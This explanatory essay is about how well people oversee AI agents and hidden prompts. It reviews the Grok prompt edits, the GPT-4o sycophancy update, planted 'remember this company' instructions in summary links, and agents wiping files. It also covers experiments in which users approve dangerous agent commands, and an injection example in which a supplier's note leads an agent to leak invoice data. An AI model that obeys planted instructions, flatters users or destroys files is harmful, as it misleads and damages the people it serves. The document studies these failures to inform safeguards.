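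In July, people who read Grok's published prompts probably blamed the wrong lines. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Lucas Hansen, cofounder of a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, who attributed the shift in Grok's answers to the new lines about biased media and political incorrectness. After the Hitler posts, Willison guessed that the same lines were to blame. xAI then ran tests and blamed three other instructions, one of which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noted that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. The update that added it was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off on X.

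xAI's account deserves some caution. The company had a motive to blame obsolete code instead of a policy it had chosen, and it did not publish its tests. The programmer Ian Bicking also doubted that a prompt was the whole explanation, since a small change to a prompt would not make other companies' models praise Hitler. If Bicking is right, the same sentence can be harmless in one product and disastrous in another, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence.

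Some behaviour had no matching instruction. Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Its prompt did not tell it to do this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. Users discovered the searches because the interface displayed them.

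The New York Times ran a better test of the edits' effects. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a research organisation at the University of Chicago under the prompts xAI had used at different times. Asked which political side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left. The edits clearly affected the answers, but someone who read them could not have predicted the leftward shift on social issues such as abortion. The reporters could test only the instructions xAI had published, so their results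 do not cover the lines xAI blamed for the Hitler posts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traces the cause to training, although people often describe the incident as another system prompt failure. The company's early assessment is that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together caused the problem by weakening the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

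OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it made a stopgap edit to the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The confusion arose partly because an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, initially wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI did not publish its prompts, but someone had extracted the versions from before and after the fix. Willison (2025) set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the "vibe" phrase, which had looked like the obvious cause, was not responsible, and other observers reported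 that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

People noticed the sycophancy from the model's behaviour. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its formal evaluations and a small user trial looked good. After the launch, user feedback and two days of monitoring made the problem clear. Reading the prompt would not have warned anyone, because the sycophancy came from training.

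### Instructions in summary links

The traveller might also see a "Summarize with AI" button on a hotel blog. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that some companies use these buttons to influence what an assistant recommends later. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in industries that included health, finance and legal services. The prompts contained instructions to provide a summary and to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

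If the assistant obeys, it stores a company's advertisement as though it were the traveller's own preference. An agent that later books the London trip may favour the blog's recommended hotels because the blog is stored as a source the traveller trusts. The traveller clicked the button but agreed only to a summary.

Microsoft's researchers found the prompts by examining the links. Watching the assistant's behaviour probably would not have revealed them, because one more plausible hotel recommendation would not make a user suspicious. Users can often view what their assistant remembers and delete individual entries, but they need a reason to look.

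Microsoft did not measure whether the prompts changed anyone's recommendations. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. It does not report how many links it examined or how many people clicked on them. The 50 prompts show that companies are trying to influence recommendations this way, but not how often they try or succeed.

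### Developers that publish their prompts

Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their current products as of July 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none. Meta and DeepSeek released models that others can run with their own prompts, but kept the prompts for their hosted services private.

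When companies publish their prompts, outsiders can follow changes that individual users would struggle to detect. Using Anthropic's published prompts, Neumann and colleagues found that Claude's instructions went within months from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content. A novelist who received one refusal could not easily have told whether the rules had changed or the request was awkwardly worded. Publication also allowed the New York Times to compare Grok's prompts. For GPT-4o, outsiders had to rely on an extracted copy of its prompt.

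But both publishers left things out. xAI updated its public files by hand, and the lines it blamed in July were missing from them. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later found that Grok's website exposed prompts for its characters, including one that told the chatbot to convince users of conspiracy theories. Anthropic's published prompts cover its own website and mobile apps, not the products other companies build on its models. In September 2026, Willison found that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 still omitted crucial parts, including the rules for ending a conversation and the guidelines on web search. Willison learned this by asking Claude, which may not describe its own instructions fully reliably.

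xAI's prompt edits are easier to discover because their history is public and because Grok posts its answers where millions of people can see them. An instruction in a private travel app that costs each customer £30 would leave no such evidence. Counting scandals is therefore a poor way to judge the practice of publishing prompts, since it would make xAI look worse than companies that publish nothing.

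Estimates of how common harmful instructions are have the same bias if they rely on known cases. Suppose ten edits cause outrageous public posts and people notice nine of them, while 1,000 edits quietly distort recommendations and people notice one in 500. The record would contain nine outrageous cases and two quiet ones, although the quiet edits were a hundred times as common. Nobody has the real numbers. Researchers can calculate rates for skill files because they can scan everything in a public registry, but they have no equivalent list of commercial agents' prompts to sample.

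## Usage records of people meeting terms, warnings and approval prompts

Software can record what people do when they see a licence, a warning or an approval prompt. They are using their own computers and often spending their own money, so their behaviour is more realistic than answers to a survey. However, a log records that someone clicked "proceed" but not why.

### Software licences

Bakos and colleagues used records from American households that had agreed to install software logging each web page they visited and how long they stayed. The published study covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

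A 2009 version of the study, covering 45,091 households and 66 companies, explains in more detail how Bakos and colleagues reached this figure. Many people visit a software company's website to find a manual or fix a problem, so the researchers defined shoppers in three ways. They counted a licence page as opened if someone stayed on it for at least one second. The table combines each person's visits to a company during January 2007.

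| Definition of a shopper | Shoppers at software retailers | Opened the licence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least two pages | 63,272 | 53 | 0.08% |
| Viewed at least five pages | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% |
| Began to check out | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

Half of the people who opened a retailer's licence left within about 29 seconds, long enough to read about 6% of the text. The licences averaged 2,277 words, which would take most adults eight to ten minutes to read.

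Shoppers could have learned about the terms elsewhere, so the researchers also checked visits to 25 popular sites with product reviews or technology news. In 148,552 browsing sessions, three people opened a page about licence terms. Two of them downloaded a program that analyses licences, and the third looked at a mock licence.

People were somewhat more likely to open a licence if the software was free or the company had low revenue. This fits the idea that people read when they suspect a bad term, though the effect was small. In the records, someone who saved a licence to read later would look the same as someone who had glanced at it. The households had also all accepted being tracked, so they may have worried less than most people about what they agreed to.

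In 2009, the American Law Institute, an organisation that drafts model legal principles, recommended that online sellers make buyers click "I agree" next to the licence, hoping that more people would read and compare the terms. Marotta-Wurgler tested this in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, using records from the same panel that covered 47,399 households and 81 software sellers. Some sellers only linked to the licence somewhere on their site, while others made buyers click "I agree" beside a link to it.

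Requiring shoppers to click "I agree" increased the share who opened the licence by 0.36 percentage points, averaged over six ways of counting visits and shoppers, or one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. Even among buyers who had to click, only 3 of 205 opened it. Three other sellers displayed the full licence beside the button. Half of their visitors spent 65 seconds or less on that page, where they also had to enter details such as their name, address or card number.

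Sellers chose their own designs, so the companies that required a click may have differed in other ways. When Marotta-Wurgler adjusted for differences between products, companies and shoppers, the required click had no clear benefit.

Marotta-Wurgler (2017), in *Divulgación como Mecanismo para prevenir la Falla de Mercado*, a Spanish translation of a related study, breaks the results down by the licence's distance from the normal purchase path. People opened the licence in 23 of 8,110 shopping visits (0.28%) when it was one click away and in 13 of 49,079 (0.03%) when it was three clicks away. Moving a licence closer might therefore multiply its readers by ten while more than 99% of shoppers still don't open it. A travel company that put its operator instructions one click from the "book" button would probably see similar results.

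Opening the licence also made little difference to what people bought. Marotta-Wurgler (2012) reports in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that readers were equally likely to buy the software however one-sided its licence was. The measure of one-sidedness compared 23 common terms with the default rules of American commercial law, adding a point for each term better for the buyer and subtracting one for each term worse. Readers may have misunderstood the terms, or understood them and not cared. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on purchases, because shoppers who viewed at least five pages opened an optional licence in only 44 visits.

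### Browser warnings

Web browsers provide strong evidence that people heed some of the things that stand between them and what they want, although the licence records might suggest otherwise. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page and advised the user to leave, but let them continue.

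Firefox and Chrome users continued past 9% to 23% of warnings about malware (harmful software) and phishing (sites that trick people into revealing passwords and other secrets). They continued past a larger share of SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot verify a website's identity: 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

Chrome let users continue past an SSL warning with one click, while Firefox required three clicks and a second dialog. Firefox then stored the exception by default, so the user would not see the same warning again. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, which gave its users more practice at dismissing it. Akhawe and Felt found evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see more often.

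The number of clicks can't fully explain the gap between 33% and 70%. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Because people choose their browsers, the two groups of users may also differ, and Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled users ignore more warnings. The figures therefore suggest that design matters a lot, but don't show how much of the gap is due to design.

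Continuing past a warning can be reasonable. SSL warnings often appear because a website's owner has set up the server badly, and a user who recognises this may reasonably continue. Almost everyone who continued past a malware or phishing warning, however, was taking a real risk, because the browsers' list of such sites contained very few errors. Some users were clearly making choices. A fifth of the Firefox users who bypassed an SSL warning also changed a default setting as they did so, and Chrome users responded differently to different types of SSL error. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that responses to Chrome's malware warning also depended on the user's browsing history.

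Google later tested new wording for SSL warnings. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that the work had some success, but relatively few users understood the threat or which data was at risk. The researchers called this disappointing because they considered understanding a warning more important than obeying it.

Adherence to a malware warning is useful even without comprehension, because leaving is almost always the right decision. A company could reasonably design the warning to push people to leave, even if they never learn what malware is. The same approach would work badly for an agent's approval prompts. Most of the agent's requests are probably harmless, so pushing users to refuse them would mainly stop the agent from doing its job. Comprehension matters more for these prompts because users need to tell the few bad requests from the rest.

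People ignore some kinds of message far more often than others. More than 99% of shoppers ignored software licences, while at least three-quarters of users heeded malware and phishing warnings. Part of the reason is probably that these warnings interrupted people, named an immediate danger and offered an easy way out. Licences do none of these things, and many approval prompts interrupt people without doing the other two.

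### Approval rates for a coding agent

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people respond to an agent's approval prompts. They cover Claude Code, which writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. In its default mode at the time, users had to approve a command or file change before it went ahead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

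Anthropic attributes the high rates largely to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It had a reason to emphasise this, since both accounts promote a mode that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. Anthropic also acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands that people should approve.

An approval rate can't measure inattention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and so approves 99.0% of requests. A reviewer who refuses just one of the 10, and no safe requests, approves 99.9%. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though the second reviewer lets through nine dangerous actions.

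Real users also refuse safe requests, perhaps because they have changed their mind or prefer another method. In general,

Approval rate = 1 − *d* × *s* − (1 − *d*) × *f*

Here *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and *f* is the share of safe requests that the user refuses. The table applies this to four imaginary reviewers of the same 1,000 requests.

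| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99.0% |
| Catches a tenth of the danger | 1 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99.9% |
| Catches all the danger but is fussy | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97.0% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97.0% |

The last two reviewers match Anthropic's August figure exactly, although one stops every dangerous action and the other stops almost none. Users refused about 30 of every 1,000 requests, so if more than 30 were dangerous, they must have missed some. If fewer were dangerous, the 97% approval rate could reflect anything from perfect attention to none. Measuring users' attention requires knowing which requests are dangerous, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands in a separate test.

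The rise in the approval rate from 93% in March to 97% in August is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but equally careful users would also have approved a larger share of requests if Claude made fewer bad ones by August. Neither source gives the number of prompts or users behind its figure, or how long people looked at a prompt before answering.

Claude Code can present a plan for a task and ask the user to approve it. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they clearly don't approve everything they see. A plan describes a whole piece of work, which the user can compare with what they wanted. Permission prompts often appear in the middle of a project, and Anthropic says users can have to answer dozens or hundreds a day.

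The contrast suggests that people exercise more judgement over decisions about the task itself. It doesn't mean that they examine plans 13 times as carefully, because someone may reject a harmless plan simply to ask for a change. The traveller booking a London trip might reject a plan with the wrong hotel, then approve every step the agent takes to book the right one.

### Broad rules and switched-off prompts

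Approval rates cover only the requests that users still see, and many Claude Code users have set up standing rules that approve some requests automatically. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created such a rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python code to run.

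The wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created rules. Almost half of users had given the agent nearly unlimited permission in the first case, and about a quarter in the second. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had, at least once, either used this setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Because the second figure includes people who did so only once, it is a weaker measure of everyday use.

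A standing rule can be sensible when it saves many interruptions at little risk, such as one that lets an agent run a code formatter. A rule that allows all Python programs is riskier because the agent can write the program. A user might create the rule after approving a harmless test, and the agent could later write and run a script that deletes a folder, and the user would see no prompt.

In the new mode, Anthropic sets these broad rules aside so that the automated check can examine the commands they would otherwise let through. Narrower rules still apply. Anthropic has a record of the user's agreement to both kinds of rule, but it treats agreement to the broad ones as too weak a safeguard to act on.

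### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen when approval fails, using 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

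The damage was often serious. Agents wiped entire drives, overwrote source code and leaked passwords. In the cases of harm or attack where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, so a user who notices the problem afterwards often cannot fully undo it.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, someone had a prompt to review, but it gave too little information for a good decision. Some reports involved both problems.

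Paying more attention would have done little to help users with uninformative prompts, because the prompts showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it lets any code in that file run. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a long shell script, and one option was to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. Choosing that option could have permitted later edits to other files.

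Zhong and colleagues conclude that "excessive, uninformative approval prompts drive users to always allow". This explanation is plausible and fits Anthropic's figures on broad rules, but the reports can't establish the cause. They contain no comparison group of users with fewer or clearer prompts, and people seldom complain publicly about a dangerous request that they noticed and refused.

The reports also can't show how much riskier automatic approval is. It was a factor in 28% of them, but a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts off, so the share could be that high even if prompts prevented very little harm. The two figures cover different products and periods, so even this comparison is uncertain. A proper estimate would require the number of harmful actions per session with prompts on and off, for similar users doing similar work.

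In 21 of the reports, the agent was vulnerable to planted instructions, for example in project files or web pages. A user may be unable to recognise such an attack from an approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues describe a hypothetical project that includes a malicious component. The agent requests permission to run "cargo build", an ordinary command for assembling a program. The command gives the user no reason to refuse, but once it runs, the component copies the user's login key.

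## Experiments that test whether people notice a bad term or a dangerous request

Approval rates can't measure attention, so experimenters write a term or request that a careful reader would refuse, put it where people normally click straight through, and count the refusals.

The number of people who refuse can overstate or understate how many noticed the bad term or dangerous request. People may refuse without noticing it, because they distrust the company or have lost interest, or they may notice it and accept anyway because they expect no harm. Experimenters can check for this by recording how often people also refuse harmless requests, asking what they saw, and giving them something to lose, but few do all three.

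### An invented social network

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 undergraduates sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service allowed it to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. The researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022). This time the terms required users to give up a kidney, which a surgeon would remove within six months at the user's expense. Users who could not spare a kidney would owe a substitute, such as a hand or an eyeball.

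| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 78% |
| Time needed to read the terms of service | 15–17 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
| Average time spent on the terms | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Median time spent on the terms | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83% |
| Noticed the planted clauses, by the researchers' count | 2% | 0.8% (kidney clause) |

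In the second experiment, the researchers used an open question about any concerns to judge who had noticed the kidney clause. Four people (0.8%) mentioned it. This is a minimum, because others may have seen it, taken it for a joke and written nothing. Most of the 83 people who refused the terms probably did so for some reason other than the clause, so their number isn't a better estimate. They had spent no longer on the page than those who accepted, and the survey continued whichever button people chose.

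Reading times are stronger evidence. In the older group, 72% spent a minute or less on the 4,741-word terms. Even a fast reader would have covered only about 6% of the text in a minute. A few people may have skipped to the payment section, which contained the kidney clause, but there is little sign of this in the comments.

The older participants also described their habits more favourably than their behaviour justified. When asked whether they often clicked "join" without reading the terms, 43% of those who gave a clear answer said they didn't do so often or even sometimes. Yet 78% of the whole group had just agreed to NameDrop's privacy policy without opening it.

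Participants had good reasons not to take the clauses seriously. Sophos News (2016) pointed out that no court would make anyone surrender a child. According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the students also believed that their university was working with NameDrop and that they were helping to evaluate the site before its launch.

The first-born clause's unenforceability could explain why someone might see it and agree anyway, but not why so few people saw it. A person has to read a clause before dismissing it, and half of the students had finished with the terms within 14 seconds. Trust in the university is a better explanation, since people who think someone has vetted a site have less reason to read its terms. But such trust can't be the main reason that people skip terms, because the software shoppers that Bakos and colleagues tracked were dealing with ordinary companies and opened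 licences far less often than the students opened NameDrop's privacy policy (at most 0.2% against 26%).

The experiments are therefore good evidence that people don't read terms, but we can't infer much from them about what people would knowingly accept. If anything, the absurd clauses were unusually easy for skimmers to notice. They would be much more likely to miss a line in a travel app's terms about favouring partner hotels.

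### Familiar-looking dialogs and phone permissions

People may also accept a request because of what it looks like. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made users less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell judged how much thought went into each response by its speed and by whether the user opened the online help. They concluded that licence agreements had probably trained people to accept similar dialogs blindly.

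Accepting was not a mistake in the abstract design, so the experiment can't show how many users would have accepted something harmful. It does show that presentation alone can change the answers of a very large group. An agent's approval prompt that looks like other dialogs on the computer may get the same automatic response.

Phone permissions are more like agents' requests because they name specific powers, such as reading messages. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied these permissions in *Android Permissions*. At the time, Android phones listed all of an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users could only accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others choose and install a coupon app on their own phones, without revealing their interest in security.

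Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the list was there, and ten (42%) didn't know it existed. In the online survey, a similar share (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was higher, at 40.5%, but still a minority among respondents whose answers to standard questions marked them as most protective of their privacy.

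People who looked at a permission often did not understand it. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 (2.6%) answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers included at least one right choice. Some of the errors were still serious. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card (32%) as knew it let an app place calls (35%).

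Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to look at it. One had stopped worrying about apps that requested the phone's location because so many did. About 90% of apps displayed some permission warning, so the list rarely helped people tell a suspicious app from an ordinary one.

A fifth of the people in the laboratory, however, could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of a permission. Felt and colleagues suggest that such users could protect others by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read while choosing an app. This is a more practical version of the informed-minority argument, but it doesn't extend to a prompt to approve a single action in one traveller's email account, because the prompt has no reviews and nobody else will see it.

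### How repetition wears attention down

*Habituation* is the decline in attention to a message as it is repeated. It is mostly unconscious, so a person can intend to read every warning and still take in less each time.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied habituation, the weakening of people's response to something they see repeatedly. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 40 different security warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary pictures of software so that the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness. Activity in brain areas that process images fell as warnings recurred within a session. The average number of places where people's eyes rested on a warning dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

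Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment because lying in a scanner is very unlike installing an app, and because looking at fewer parts of a familiar picture need not lead to a bad decision. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these four permissions before starting, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

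Students whose warnings always looked the same went from rejecting 87% of risky apps to rejecting 55%. The rejection rate fell less in a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

The researchers' statistical model describes the decline for unchanging warnings, leaving aside the recovery after a day's rest:

Log-odds of rejecting a risky app = 2.08 − 0.027 × *n*

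Here *n* is the number of warnings the student has already seen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of rejecting divided by the chance of accepting. The formula gives a rejection rate of 89% at the start and 54% after 71 warnings, the average for the three weeks. Each warning lowers the odds of rejecting the next risky app by less than 3%.

Inattention may be only part of the explanation. Students who installed a risky app and saw nothing bad happen could have learned that the warnings didn't matter, or grown tired of searching for safe apps to finish the day's task. Habituation is probably part of the cause, given the brain scans, but the scans and the data on rejected apps came from different people. The practical result is similar for an agent's user either way, because nothing bad happens after most approvals.

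Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* found, in two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment, that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings. This may happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Someone who dismisses dozens of calendar reminders a day may therefore be less attentive to an agent's approval prompt, even the first time they see one.

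### One dangerous command in a coding session

Vance and colleagues also review a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, who showed people the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A much larger experiment with a coding agent thirteen years later produced almost the same figure.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

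The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). With this many people, chance would shift that figure by only about two percentage points. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is only slightly more than the share of all permission requests that Claude Code's ordinary users refuse, which is about 3%.

The drop from 17% to 5% cuts the odds of refusal to about a quarter, the same cut that the formula for the students predicts after 50 warnings. Part of this match is surely luck, because the students' warnings were spread over weeks. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw that prompt late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

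Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands, and readers can use its totals to work out how the two kinds of review overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so human approval as a backup to the check would have added very little protection in this experiment.

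Anthropic's testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because a command that deletes everything is a disaster on a programmer's own computer but may be harmless in a temporary test environment. Some testers may have understood the command and reasonably approved it, much as a student might laugh at the first-born clause and click "agree". They were also paid to complete a coding task. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and the command was obviously dangerous. The low stakes could explain much of the 13.6%. They explain the fall to 5% less well, unless testers became more confident over time that nothing in the environment mattered.

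Anthropic has an interest in promoting the automated check. That is little reason to doubt a simple count that an outside vendor recorded, but it is a reason to ask what the company left out. Its post doesn't list the commands or report how many safe commands the testers or the check blocked in the experiment. The number of safe commands blocked matters because a check that blocked most of a programmer's ordinary work would also score well on dangerous commands. Until someone repeats the experiment with people working on their own code, the 13.6% figure is best read as strong evidence that users miss many obvious dangers, and as a rough guide to how many.

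### Rarity and forewarning

An informal online game gave a very different result. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), a software developer reports on more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught 66.3% of them. They caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, which are probably the nearest match to Anthropic's.

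This vigilance also led players to refuse safe commands. They refused a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, and many came from a technology forum, so they were probably keener and better informed than most users.

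Two other experiments included many bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the task the user had assigned. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers received 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, and 20 of the volunteers saw an ordinary approval prompt.

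| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | What participants knew | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warnings | About a third | Exactly which permissions to reject | 87%, falling to 55% |
| Wauters | About a third | That threats would appear | 66% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | What the agent's tasks were | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | That they were reviewing an agent | 45% |
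| Anthropic | One per session | That someone was evaluating them | 14% |

Yan's figure understates how careful participants were, because it counts a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Without that call, they refused 68% of the remaining overreach.

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause, but rarity very likely accounts for part of the gap. Psychologists have found that in visual search, such as when airport screeners look for weapons or radiologists look for tumours, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises two likely reasons: people become less willing to report a target, and they give up searching sooner.

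Becoming less willing to raise an alarm can be sensible. A reviewer who sees something suspicious can combine it with how common danger is:

Odds of danger after looking = odds of danger before looking × strength of the evidence

Suppose a command looks odd in a way that is ten times as common among dangerous commands as among safe ones. In Wauters's game, where about a third of commands are threats, this command has an 84% chance of being dangerous, so a player should refuse it. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is 1%, so a user who approves it is usually right.

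This reasoning doesn't excuse approving a clearly dangerous command, because the evidence of danger is then strong enough almost no matter how rare such commands are. A better explanation for Anthropic's result is that testers stop looking for danger too early. After approving 50 harmless commands, a tester may read only the first word of the next one.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed data from a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the data covered about 200 million trials and that the finding has held up several times since. Searching a picture of a suitcase is different from reading a command or a hotel booking, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents,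 though its direction probably does.

The players and Vance's students knew what they were looking for, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were there to write code. People who don't know they are searching for anything have no reason to keep checking a prompt once it looks normal. But telling users that dangerous requests are rare and easy to miss would probably not help much. Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024), in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*, note that explicitly warning people about the effect of rarity has failed to remove it.

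Ordinary users of agents are more like the testers than the players. They are busy with something else, nobody has told them to expect a bad request, and most may go weeks without seeing one. But they have more at stake than either group, and no experiment has yet measured how much that matters.

### Careful people who still miss the danger

Some bad requests look harmless even to an attentive reviewer. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, only someone who knew how the agent had made the file could see the problem.

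Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction and a history of the agent's actions approved between 24% and 33%, depending on how the researchers arranged the information. Every group saw the same proportion of unsafe requests, so rarity can't explain the difference. The volunteers with the extra information took a median of 33 to 39 seconds over each decision, compared with 16 for those without it, and they approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Each group had only 20 unpaid volunteers, none of whom had already answered dozens of prompts that day.

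Showing people more information helps only if they use it. Wauters's players most often missed the threat in "npm run analyze", a command that runs a script stored in the project. They approved it 65% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, including a part that sent data to an outside server. The players were being timed, and the familiar command gave them little reason to read the script above it.

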